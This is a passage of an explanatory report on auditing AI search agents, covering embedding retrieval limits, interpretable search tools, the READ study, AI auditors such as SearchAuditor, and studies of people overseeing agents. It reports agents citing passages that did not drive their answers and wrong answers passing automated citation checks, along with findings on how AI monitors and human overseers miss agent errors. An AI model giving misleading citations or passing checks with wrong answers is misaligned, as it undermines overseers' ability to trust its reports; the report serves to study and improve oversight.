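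A document may also be hard to find with almost any query. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured this for people, places and other things with Wikipedia pages. For each one, they used related subjects as queries, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church. They mixed its page with 799 unrelated ones and counted how often it ranked in the top 50. With Contriever, an older embedding model, it did so about 11% of the time on average, compared with 6% for a random ranking.

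Researchers could partly predict which pages a model would miss from the pages' vectors alone. Across eight embedding models, the predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.64 to 0.78. When the researchers added background text about the subjects most at risk to documents that mentioned them, average nDCG on three benchmarks rose by 4.5 points out of 100. A shop could use such a test to find policies that its search is likely to miss, but the test would show only the general risk, not why a particular query failed.

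### SPLADE and ColBERT

Some search tools produce a more readable score, so the auditor doesn't need a separate method to reconstruct the reasons for a match. One example is SPLADE, a learned sparse retrieval method introduced in 2021. It uses a language model to give each query and document a weight for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. Most weights are zero, but words that don't appear in the text can also receive weight. To score a match, SPLADE multiplies the query's weight for each entry by the document's weight for the same entry, then adds the results.

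With invented weights, the match between the query "refund unopened" and the shop's policy might look like this:

| Word | Weight in query | Weight in policy | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| unopened | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| reimbursement | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.64 |

The auditor can see that the policy earned 1.20 points for "refund" without containing the word. If the search had missed the policy, a zero in that row would have shown that the model hadn't linked the policy to "refund". The table doesn't explain why the model assigned 0.8, but it lets the auditor investigate one word instead of a whole vector.

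Park and colleagues built a similar tool from their autoencoder's features. It works like BM25 but matches concepts instead of words. They compared it with other tools on MS MARCO, using the reciprocal-rank measure described above. They also reported results for the 988 of 6,980 queries where BM25 hadn't put the correct passage in its top 1,000.

| Tool | What the auditor can read | All queries | Queries BM25 failed |
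|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words in both texts | 0.183 | 0 |
| SPLADE v2 | Weighted words, including added ones | 0.340 | 0.106 |
| Concept search | Features with generated descriptions | 0.368 | 0.143 |
| SimLM | One similarity score | 0.411 | 0.185 |

In this comparison, the tools that were easier to read also ranked passages less well. The gap may be smaller now, since the comparison excluded later versions of SPLADE that perform better. It also used single searches on short web passages, so an agent couldn't reword a failed BM25 query.

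ColBERT, introduced in 2020, keeps a vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. For every token in the query, it finds the most similar token in the document, and then it adds up these best similarities:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the vector of the query's *i*th token and *d*ⱼ that of the document's *j*th token. The auditor can see that "refund" matched "reimbursement" and how much the pair added to the score. If a document is missing from the results, the auditor can also see which query words had no close match in it. However, each pair's similarity is the product of two unlabelled vectors. Those vectors also depend on the surrounding text, so "refund" could match an unexpected word because of its context.

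### Combinations that no query can return

Even a perfectly trained embedding model can't return every combination of documents if its vectors contain too few numbers. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and documents A, B, C and D lie in that order around a circle. A query is also a point on the circle, and its two nearest documents are always neighbours, so a query for two documents can return A and B but not A and C. Rearranging the documents doesn't help, because four documents make six pairs and only four can be neighbours.

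Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version of this limit. They asked what it would take for every possible group of *k* documents, out of *n*, to be the exact top-*k* result of some query. They also required a minimum gap of 2γ between the lowest score in the group and the highest score outside it. Vectors with *d* numbers can do this only if

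C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible groups. Each group needs its own query vector, and the required gap forces these vectors apart. Only a limited number of points can fit on a sphere at that distance from one another, so more groups require more dimensions.

The proven minimum vector length is low for typical searches. With a gap of 0.2, a top-ten search needs vectors of at least 23 numbers for a shop with 1,000 documents and at least 52 for one with a million. Many embedding models use around 1,000 numbers. The minimum exceeds that only for much longer result lists, such as the top 1,000 of a million documents, where it reaches 3,296.

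The team argues that the practical limit is stricter. They adjusted sets of artificial vectors directly, without any text or language model, until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. Extending the trend from small vectors, they estimated that vectors of 1,024 numbers would fail at about 4 million documents. But this estimate depends partly on how they adjusted the vectors. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues found in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (May 2026) that a different training objective succeeded with much shorter vectors.

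The limit also depends on requiring a gap between scores. Bangachev and colleagues explain that without this requirement, vectors of 2*k* + 1 numbers are enough for a collection of any size, or 21 numbers for a top-ten search. But the gaps may then be tiny. For 1,000 documents, the gap guaranteed by the construction they analyse is less than 10⁻⁶⁶, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. They also prove that the largest possible gap needs vectors whose length grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, which helps explain why fairly short vectors work on very large collections.

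To test real models, Weller and colleagues created LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short profiles listing things people like. Each query asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. BM25 was almost perfect, while the embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100. This was partly because the queries and profiles used the same words. When the team replaced the liked items with synonyms in a 46-profile version, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and one Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 39%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

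Vector length can't be the main reason for the embedding models' poor results. Weller's team found that 12 numbers per vector were enough for the 46-profile version, but much longer vectors from real models failed on it. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that length alone doesn't explain the failures.

In October 2026, Wikum and colleagues identified a more likely cause. The embedding models had mostly put the documents in suitable places but failed to turn the queries into the right vectors. For 20 datasets, the researchers kept the document vectors fixed and calculated the best query vector they could find for each query. They then retrieved as many documents as there were relevant ones. On nearly every dataset, searches with the calculated vectors found at least 95% of the relevant documents, while searches with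 the models' own query vectors rarely found more than half.

Further training helped only with queries the models had already seen. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct profiles for new ones. A ColBERT-style model with the same training data found 99.8%. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved that for some sets of queries and documents, single vectors would have to be exponentially long to rank every relevant document above the others. They also proved that several vectors per text could do this at a manageable size.

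The theorem does little to explain a particular miss because, as Weller and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't predict which kinds of combination a model will fail to return. It also applies to a single query with exactly *k* results. If the shop's agent needs both the returns policy and the notice that excludes sale items, and no query returns both in its top ten, the agent can search for each separately.

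## What did a search tool built for auditing achieve?

Tamang and colleagues released READ, a lexical search tool, in August 2026. They designed it so that people could check every step of an agent's search. In their tests, an agent with READ answered far more questions correctly than systems that relied on embedding search. It didn't clearly beat BM25, which cost about a third as much, and its answers were grounded less often than BM25's.

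### Figures without units or years

The test document was the 780-page Gujarat report, which contains the state government's accounts for 2024–25. Table rows make up 86.8% of the lines, and each distinct number appears 3.68 times on average.

Most of the summary tables are in crore, but Statement No. 18, which covers the government's loans, is in lakh. An amount of 10,597.61 lakh is 105.98 crore, so confusing the units makes an answer wrong by a factor of 100.

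When the team cut the text into fixed-size chunks, up to 67.4% of the chunks with numbers had no unit. For READ's competitors, the team wrote a chunker that copies headers. This reduced the share without a unit to 0.3%, but 27% to 30% still lacked a fiscal year, whatever the chunk size. An agent with READ can avoid this problem by reading up from a figure to the header.

### Four operations

READ works on a text version of the PDF. The agent can list the files, show a file's headings with their line numbers, search for a string, or read a range of lines. By default, a search returns up to 25 matches, each with its line number and a little surrounding text.

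One question was about the difference between the state's fiscal deficit (how much its spending exceeded its income, excluding borrowing) and its revenue surplus (what was left of its regular income after day-to-day spending). The agent searched for the title of the relevant statement and for both terms, looked through the headings, and read lines 365–450 and 1023–1120. The first range contained both figures, 47 lines apart. The agent subtracted 18,942.94 from 48,964.89 and correctly answered ₹30,021.95 crore. Answering the question took 49 seconds and cost $0.097.

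A single embedding search took 11 seconds and cost $0.021. It returned the surplus but not the deficit, so the model reasonably answered that it couldn't calculate the difference.

Anyone with the same text can open lines 365–450 and see the same lines as the agent. The log also shows that the agent searched for "Fiscal Deficit" twice, and Tamang and colleagues count it in READ's favour that a reader can see the wasted step.

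The team published the line numbers that each system saw but not the text, so anyone repeating a search must first download and convert the PDF. The release includes commands for this and a program that warns if the line numbers no longer match. The paper's reference leads only to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Finance Accounts (Volume-I) 2024-25*, but the test used figures from Statements 17 and 18, which are in a second volume.

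READ's matching rule is also more complicated than grep's. The software ignores capitals and formatting marks, and compares the query with two altered copies of each line. One copy has spaces in place of the borders between table cells. The other has no borders, spaces or thousands separators, so "48964.89" matches "48,964.89", and "Fiscal Deficit" matches a line where the conversion split the phrase across three cells. A search for "1234" would also match a row with 12 in one cell and 34 in the next, which an auditor could explain only by knowing the rule.

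### Better than embeddings, but not clearly better than BM25

The team tested seven systems on 51 questions, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check grounding, they looked only at the figures in each answer.

| System | Correct | Grounded | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ without the list of headings | 66.7% | 66.7% | $0.040 |
| READ with ordinary pattern matching | 66.7% | 60.4% | $0.043 |
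| READ | 58.8% | 58.0% | $0.058 |
| BM25, one search | 51.0% | 67.3% | $0.020 |
| Hybrid, one search | 29.4% | 72.0% | $0.022 |
| Agent with embedding search | 27.5% | 42.6% | $0.050 |
| Embedding search, one search | 15.7% | 47.9% | $0.023 |

READ's 31-point lead over the agent with embedding search is too large to be due to chance. Both agents could search repeatedly, so the number of tries doesn't explain it either.

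The single-search systems received eight chunks per question. With 16, embedding search rose to 35.3%, still a statistically significant 23.5 points behind READ. The team tried 16 chunks only with single searches, so more chunks might have helped the embedding agent too.

READ answered four more questions correctly than BM25. READ alone was right on 13 questions and BM25 alone on nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. READ also cost 2.9 times as much per question. Tamang and colleagues acknowledge all this, and argue for READ based on its failure counts and ease of auditing.

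BM25's score also casts doubt on chunking as the main problem. BM25 searched the same chunks as embedding search and returned the same number, but it got 26 questions right and embedding search got eight. The embedding model probably couldn't distinguish one row of figures from another. On questions that asked for a single printed figure, BM25 scored 62.5% and embedding search 12.5%. On questions about the document's structure, such as which statement covers a subject, embedding search did as well as READ.

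The two simplified versions of READ each got four more questions right than the full version. That difference could also be due to chance, but either way the test provides no evidence that the list of headings or the special matching rule improved accuracy.

### Does groundedness measure ease of auditing?

READ was less grounded than BM25 and the hybrid, and the team says this weakens the case for READ. They suggest that a system that reads more text has more opportunities to state a figure that isn't in the text. But reading more also makes a stated figure more likely to appear somewhere in the text.

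The check may explain part of the result. The correct answer of ₹30,021.95 crore isn't grounded under the rule as the team describes it, because the agent had to calculate the figure and it appears nowhere in the accounts. Ten of the 51 questions have answers like this. READ's 58.0% implies 21 ungrounded answers, but the team lists only 11 of READ's wrong answers as ungrounded, so some of the other ten were probably correct calculations.

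Refusals also affect the scores. Embedding search's 47.9% must be 23 out of 48, but it declined to answer 12 of the 51 questions, so the team must have counted most of those refusals in the score. A refusal that contains no figures passes automatically. The hybrid declined 12 questions that it could have answered from the document, so refusals may account for part of its 72.0%.

The check can also pass a wrong answer. A common error in *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark based on financial documents, was to find the right table but read the wrong row. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial assistant that answered questions about NVIDIA and Alphabet with sample figures from AMD. Both answers passed an automatic check of their numbers and citations. In *Auditable by Construction* (2026), 16.8% of the evidence BM25 selected came from a company other than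 the one in the question. None of the systems tested there produced citations that a reader could accept without inspection.

Even a correct figure from the right row can mislead. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *State Finances Audit Report for the year 2024-25* (2026) found that Gujarat had misstated both figures in READ's example. The state had overstated its revenue surplus by ₹11,928.97 crore and understated its fiscal deficit by ₹12,383.10 crore, mainly by failing to transfer certain levies and paying too little into a fund for repaying debt. With the corrected figures, the difference would be ₹54,334.02 crore. READ's answer was still right, because the question asked about the published statement. But someone who wanted to know the true state of Gujarat's finances would have been misled, even though the line references were correct. A note on page 74 of the accounts discloses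 a small part of the problem, but the agent probably never read it.

Finding a figure in the retrieved text also doesn't prove that the model took it from there. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages and recorded which one it cited for each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model switched its citation to the altered passage 9% to 15% of the time, even though the passage it had first cited was still available. In one case, it cited the plot of a Batman cartoon to support a statement about who played the Joker in a film. The test measures how easily matching words attract a citation, so it doesn't directly show how many ordinary citations are wrong. But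 it means an auditor shouldn't assume that the lines an agent cites are the ones that led to its answer.

Groundedness is therefore a poor measure of how easy a system is to audit. READ fails the groundedness check even though its calculation is easy to follow, and the hybrid scored highest despite ranking its results with two neural models. The check is still useful for catching invented figures, and it works with any search tool whose results the harness records. *AuditKIT* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems, adds other checks, including whether the source was current, whether the user had permission to see it and whether all the necessary evidence reached the model.

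### What the logs revealed

The team used the logs to sort most of the wrong answers by cause.

| System | Evidence never reached the model | Declined an answerable question | Ungrounded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| BM25 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Agent with embedding search | 5 | 8 | 21 |
| Embedding search, one search | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| Hybrid | 15 | 12 | 5 |

These counts are more informative than accuracy alone. The two agents failed to find the evidence about equally often, but the embedding agent gave nearly twice as many ungrounded wrong answers. Tamang and colleagues think the embedding agent kept collecting plausible text and then drew conclusions that the text didn't support. They could compare the agents this way because they had logged what every system saw, including those using embeddings.

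A stricter measure is whether READ displayed a page that the team had marked as containing the evidence. It did so for only 41.3% of questions, although it answered 58.8% correctly. The likely reason is that many figures appear on several pages, and the agent sometimes found one on a page that the team hadn't marked. An auditor would then have to check that the figure had the same meaning there.

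The team also examined six questions that accounted for the simplified versions' lead over READ. Only three were search failures. In the fourth, the harness failed; in the fifth, the agent made a sign error; and in the sixth, the agent gave the right answer but with so many qualifications that it didn't count as correct.

### Damage from converting the PDF

Converting PDFs to text damaged some of the evidence before any search began. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India gives the deficit in one of Gujarat's funds as ₹26,837.65 crore. The conversion software put the digits "2683765" on one line and the comma and decimal point on the next. A search for the correct figure would therefore find nothing, and an agent that read the digits could not tell from them how large the number was.

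The team found faults in 3.0% of the rows with numbers, though only 11 rows had a figure of the wrong size. The faults were concentrated in a few places, so they could ruin one question without affecting most others. The team put two such questions in a separate category. READ and the hybrid each got one of them right, and BM25 and single embedding search got neither right.

In an earlier informal test, the team had marked a system wrong on a question about Statement No. 18. The log showed that the system had found the right lines and copied them accurately, but the error was already in the converted text. Without the log, the team would have blamed the search or the model. They note that the log of a top-k system can also reveal this kind of error.

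Other converters caused different damage. Of the four the team tried on the whole document, one packed up to 30 rows into a single table cell, another separated the row labels from their figures, and a third never finished. Other documents cause similar problems. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark that uses old US Treasury bulletins, basic agents working from the original PDFs had failure rates of 40% to 50% that its developers blamed on parsing errors such as misread numbers and misaligned tables.

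A perfect replay can't reveal errors from converting the PDF, because it reproduces the damaged text. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested a similar situation by changing one figure in the evidence given to Mistral-7B. Checking the answers against the altered evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking them against the original passage caught 77%. An auditor using READ has to compare the lines with the PDF to find conversion errors.

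### An error in the audit

In a two-question pilot before the main test, the team thought they had caught a model citing the wrong statement. They had expected this kind of failure, which an accuracy score would have missed because the answer's figures were right.

The model was right, and the error was in the team's analysis program. The program looked for headings in the usual text format to work out which statement each line belonged to. But the converter had turned the statements' running titles into table rows and split the words across cells, so the program missed the new statement's title and assigned about 100 lines to the previous statement.

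Tamang and colleagues found the error by reading the original lines, and they warn that a false finding is most likely to survive when researchers expect it. READ's numbered lines made the mistake easy to check, but the team had still misread the log even though it was complete and replayable.

They made other mistakes of this kind. Their first count of conversion damage was about 40 times too high because it included the two dots that mean "nil" in the accounts. In an early run, Gemini sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the grading program marked as wrong. An auditor looking only at the grades would have mistaken this harness problem for a failure to answer the question.

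### How far the results go

All the main results come from one document and one model. The document is mostly tables, and the questions usually contain words that an agent can search for. The team says embeddings may have an advantage when the question and the text use different words, as in the shop's case.

The team also wrote the questions, and all three members work for TwoSpoon, the company that paid for the study. They reduced the risk of errors by having a program check each expected answer against the text, but that doesn't address their choice of questions.

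Tamang and colleagues' first question set had 25 questions and showed no significant difference between any two systems. They then noticed that no question required choosing a column in a wide table, and later that 31 of 36 questions drew on pages 2 to 18. They added questions to fill both gaps. The additions were reasonable, but the team knew they covered material on which chunk-based search was weak. Embedding search's accuracy fell from 24.0% to 16.7% and then 15.7% as the set grew. The team says readers should treat the final result as one the team "sought and found".

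Only the study's authors diagnosed failures, and they had built the tool and knew the accounts well. They didn't ask anyone else to work out why a search had failed, with either READ or embedding search.

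## How well do people and AI monitors find where a search went wrong?

Researchers have tested AI auditors and, in smaller studies, people. The best AI auditor found the exact step where a search went wrong in fewer than half of failed trajectories, and people often approved wrong answers after looking through an agent's record. None of these studies compared lexical search with embedding search, and Tamang and colleagues didn't test outside auditors.

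### An AI auditor for failed searches

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) collected 1,243 failed trajectories from web research agents. Eight open-weight models ran in the same harness, with one tool for searching the web and another for visiting pages. The trajectories averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, of which 49,100 were tool results. A few very long runs raise these averages, and the medians were 43 messages and 39,400 tokens.

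Annotators marked a critical step in each trajectory, the agent's earliest decision that led it toward the wrong answer. Correcting that decision would have left the agent able to reach the right answer. Annotators also marked a short range of messages around the step that they would accept as correct locations for it, and chose one of six causes for the error.

| Cause | What the agent did | Share |
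|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Found possible answers but compared or updated them badly | 27.2% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for or opened the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a source without checking it | 16.5% |
| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing | 11.3% |
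| Unsupported answer | Guessed, with none of the other causes present | 3.0% |

In one case of constraint neglect, the question asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two ways. The agent considered 1729 early on and rejected it because it isn't a cube. Its final answer was 1729. (No such cube exists, by Fermat's Last Theorem.)

An auditor in this test receives the question, the wrong answer and the whole trajectory. It knows that the answer is wrong but not what the right one is, and it can't run any searches. SearchAuditor, the team's own system, works in four stages:

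1. The same language model audits the trajectory three times, with different instructions. One audit follows no set method. Another splits the question into conditions and traces each unsupported one back to the decision where the agent committed itself without checking. The third drafts a minimal plan for answering the question, then goes through the agent's decisions in order until one leads to the failure.
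2. Software gathers the messages around each step that the audits proposed and around the final answer, and adds an outline of the whole run.
3. An adjudicator, which is the same model again, picks the critical step and the cause. It must cite messages as evidence, and it may side with one audit against the other two.
4. A final call writes instructions for redoing the search from that step.

The team compared this with four simpler methods. The first reads the trajectory once. The step-by-step method reads progressively longer openings of the trajectory until it finds the mistake, and binary search repeatedly halves the trajectory. AgentRx, an earlier system, checks the trajectory against a list of constraints. These are the results with GPT-5.5.

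| Method | Exact step | Step in accepted range | Cause | Range and cause both right | Seconds per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 38.3% | 51.9% | 52.0% | 32.9% | 39 |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 45.5% | 46.9% | 27.0% | 326 |
| Binary search | 39.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 29.4% | 133 |
| AgentRx | 36.9% | 51.0% | 50.9% | 32.7% | 95 |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 38.1% | 214 |

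SearchAuditor scored higher than every alternative, but it beat a single reading by only about 3 to 7 points and took more than five times as long. It found the exact step less often with Claude Opus 4.8 (39.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.1%). On a sample of 300 trajectories, it scored 49.0% with an adjudicator that checked the audits against the evidence, and 44.3% when a majority vote replaced the adjudicator.

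Even with GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor identified the wrong step or the wrong cause about 62% of the time. Its audits were still useful in a separate test that didn't depend on human labels. Liang and colleagues took 213 new runs in which Kimi-K2.6 had given a wrong answer, went back to the step SearchAuditor had identified, and let the agent continue with SearchAuditor's repair instructions. This fixed 37 of the runs. Starting again from scratch fixed 20, and a general hint to reconsider, inserted at the same step, fixed 12. Instructions from the single-reading auditor fixed only nine. The team thinks a poor diagnosis did worse than starting again because a resumed agent keeps the flawed reasoning that led to its mistake.

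### How far can the human labels be trusted?

These scores measure agreement with human annotators, who may also be wrong. Four team members divided up the trajectories, and only one person labeled each, so the data can't show how often two people would choose the same step. Claude Opus 4.6, which had seen the correct answer, suggested possible errors before the annotators began. They could reject its suggestions, but the suggestions may still have influenced them.

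*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) did measure agreement between people. Trained annotators looked for errors in long agent trajectories and had to give specific reasons for each one. Their agreement was 0.538 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of SearchAuditor's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases on which careful people would disagree.

Liang and colleagues also discarded 431 of their initial 1,674 failed runs. They removed runs with ambiguous questions or damaged logs, runs with several equally serious errors, and runs where the decisive evidence was missing from the record. A shop's failures would include such cases, and its auditor would probably do worse on them than on the runs that were kept.

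The benchmark in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, June 2026) used more human checking. Language models proposed possible errors in 2,790 trajectories, and two experts then checked each trajectory. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on this, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per trajectory.

The benchmark divides each run into about 12 stages, and the auditor must identify which ones contain harmful errors. The team's auditor, DRIFT, lists the claims the agent relied on, checks whether evidence in the run supports them, and traces where the agent used the unsupported ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found the first error in 24.1% of 1,000 test cases and 12.0% of the harder ones. The same model without DRIFT's method found the first error in 11.3%. Using a general coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, as the auditor helped some models and hurt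 others. The two benchmarks used different models, tasks and definitions of an error, so these figures don't show that DRIFT is a worse auditor than SearchAuditor.

The experts also found harmful errors in 36.9% of the trajectories that ended with a correct answer. An operator who audits only wrong answers would miss these errors. For example, the shop's agent could misread the policy but still approve a valid refund.

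The agents in this benchmark all searched through Serper, a web search service, and those in Liang's benchmark used a general web search tool. Neither team reports separate results for lexical and embedding search.

### Faults that nobody can assign to the search tool

Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures are not retrieval failures, because only 22.8% were search coverage gaps. If so, a search tool that is easier to explain would help with less than a quarter of diagnoses. But their labeling rules make it hard to blame the tool, because the critical step has to be one of the agent's decisions. If a query was sensible but the tool ranked the right document fiftieth, the annotator must blame a later decision or discard the run.

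Their other evidence is also inconclusive. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in 25.0% of failures, so those agents had the answer and didn't use it. In the other 75%, the answer may have appeared in another form or required a calculation, or the agents may never have found it.

Agents that searched more had fewer coverage gaps. Gaps caused 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that made the fewest tool calls and 16% to 19% among those that made the most. Heavy searchers more often failed by mishandling possible answers or ignoring conditions in the question.

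The test also leaves out the main advantage that supporters claim for grep, which is that an auditor can replay a command or remove one of its filters to see what changes. The auditor in this test can't run searches, so it has to work from the record alone, whichever tool the agent used.

### Papers that the agent saw but never opened

An auditor who knows which document the agent needed can avoid some of these disputes. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) recorded agents' searches and later compared them with the right answers. Each of their 540 questions asked for one scientific paper. For every wrong answer, software checked whether the right paper had appeared in a list of results shown to the agent and whether the agent had then searched inside its text. This method is similar to Pi-Serini's four sets of documents, and it needs no language model to judge what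 went wrong.

In the September 2026 study, a model called gpt-5.6-luna searched under five sets of instructions. With all five, it used the same tool, which merged BM25 rankings of 3.16 million titles and abstracts with BM25 rankings of 7,703 full papers.

| Instructions | Correct | Never shown | Shown, not inspected | Inspected, still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the whole question | 96 | 333 | 67 | 44 |
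| Write short keyword queries | 133 | 64 | 277 | 66 |
| Keywords, with forced reading | 133 | 62 | 273 | 71 |
| Split into sub-questions | 138 | 67 | 277 | 58 |
| Revise queries after each result | 122 | 68 | 282 | 68 |

(One forced-reading run crashed and left no trajectory.)

Switching from whole-question searches to keyword queries removed most of the failures in which the agent never saw the right paper, but the number of correct answers rose by only 37. Of the 333 questions that had failed this way, 182 became cases in which the agent saw the paper but didn't inspect it. Even when the right paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never inspected it in 83 of 175 cases.

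Forced reading was an attempt to fix this. If the agent tried to search again or answer without inspecting any of the latest results, the harness made it search inside the highest-ranked paper it hadn't yet inspected. The agent made 27.4% more such inspections, but it inspected the right paper on only 199 questions, compared with 191 before. Both versions answered the same number of questions correctly, though each got 60 right that the other got wrong. The team ran each version only once, so much of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

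The right papers were probably easier to find than usual, because half of the papers in the full-text collection were answers to the benchmark's questions. Every version used BM25, so the differences come from how the agent searched and read rather than from the kind of search. The same check would work with an embedding tool, because it only compares document names.

Li and Zhao acknowledge that their logs kept excerpts of the text the agent received and left out some earlier results. An auditor can therefore establish that a paper was on the list but can't reconstruct everything the model had in its context when it answered. The auditor also can't tell whether the passages returned from inside a paper were enough to settle the question. In the 66 keyword failures where the agent inspected the right paper, it may have misread good evidence or never received any. Li and Zhao also couldn't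 confirm exactly which version of the model had answered their requests.

### Linking queries to the evidence behind them

When an agent searches for an unexpected name, an auditor may want to know where the name came from. Ning and colleagues looked for a query's new words in earlier search results. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the whole trajectory into a graph. Each query is a point, and links show what contributed to it: a condition in the question, an earlier result, a failed search the agent was retrying, or the model's own knowledge. Other links show what supports the final answer.

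Ordinary software extracts the queries and their results. A language model then decides, for one query at a time, which earlier evidence helped form it. If several results supply the same clue, the software keeps the fewest links that can explain the query and gives priority to the most recent result.

The team compared these graphs with 100 that people had drawn. In the table, precision is the share of the software's links that the people also drew, and recall is the share of the people's links that the software found. F1 combines the two.

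| Link to a query or answer from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition in the question | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.957 |
| An earlier search result | 0.797 | 0.791 | 0.769 |
| A failed search | 0.871 | 0.715 | 0.759 |
| The model's own knowledge | 0.813 | 0.784 | 0.758 |
| All links | 0.895 | 0.852 | 0.860 |

The software's overall F1 of 0.860 is respectable, but it did less well on links from earlier results, which an auditor needs most. About a fifth of the links it drew from earlier results were wrong by the human standard, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. The software needed to work through each trajectory piece by piece. In a test on 50 of the trajectories, GPT-5.2 found only 3.9% of the links when it had to draw the entire graph in one go. The full method cost about $1.88 per trajectory with the same model.

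The graphs can also help predict which answers are wrong. Sang and colleagues scored 1,350 trajectories on how well the evidence led to the answer, whether the searches behind the answer covered the question's conditions, and how much the agent relied on its own knowledge. These scores distinguished right from wrong answers with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.2 reading the full trajectory.

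A well-connected graph can still lead to a wrong answer. One agent assumed without evidence that a question was about Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic, then kept collecting facts about them even though some of its results contradicted the question. The run scored well because its searches were connected to each other.

The method also can't recover an influence that the log doesn't record, and it has no place in the log to mark for a query the agent never made. All five agents in the study searched the web, and the team doesn't report error rates by kind of search.

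### People tend to trust a sensible-looking process

People can miss a mistake even when they have the full record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, although the information was on display.

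The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. The comparison is rough because participants did different tasks with each design. When participants accepted wrong answers, they often said it was because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

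For the third study, the team built a new interface around the checklist. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than they had been with the original interface.

*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) found similar overconfidence. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

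A better display can help people look things up in an agent's record. In *AgentGUI* (July 2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, where its time had gone and what had gone wrong. They got 93% right with a new interface and 80% with an ordinary dashboard. Most of the questions were about facts in the record, and answering those is easier than judging whether a reasonable-looking decision was a mistake.

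These results complicate the case for readable search commands because they show that people can understand a process and still approve its wrong result. An auditor who sees `grep "refund"` followed by `grep "money back"` can follow the search easily and may conclude that the agent was thorough. An unexplained similarity score might make the same auditor more suspicious, but none of these studies tested this.

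### Do explanations of search results help?

Older research on search engines gives mixed evidence. In *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021), Rahimi, Kim and colleagues asked 51 online workers to pick the relevant document from a list of five. Some lists showed only extracts, and others added a few words on which aspect of the subject each document covered. With these explanations, the share of correct choices rose from 66% to 91%, and the average time to pick the relevant document fell from 32.4 to 25.4 seconds.

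The researchers made the lists by hand from sections of Wikipedia articles. The task was to find the section on a given aspect, so an accurate label nearly gave away the answer. The explanations described what a document was about, not why a search engine had ranked it where it did. Every list contained the right document, so the study did not test explanations of searches that failed to find it.

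Rahimi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people found word matches obvious, so pointing them out added little. Word matches are what grep and BM25 can explain best. Still, an auditor's job differs from that of a person choosing a web page, because the auditor may need to prove that a particular word caused the result.

People may not think to ask for explanations of search results. Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, interviewed 12 people without technical backgrounds. When asked what would help them judge results, none mentioned explanations, and two never fully grasped the idea. When asked directly, most thought explanations would help with every kind of search in the study except questions with a single clear answer, for which ten called them unhelpful. Participants were more interested in explanations for high-stakes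 searches, such as medical ones, and wanted to know whether a source was trustworthy. Many found Google's explanations too broad or obvious, such as the explanation that a result suited their region when that region was the United States.

These interviews are weak evidence about auditors, because a shop manager investigating a wrongly refused refund has a stronger reason to read an explanation than someone looking for a recipe. The interviews do suggest that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out what people want to know.

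### The missing comparison

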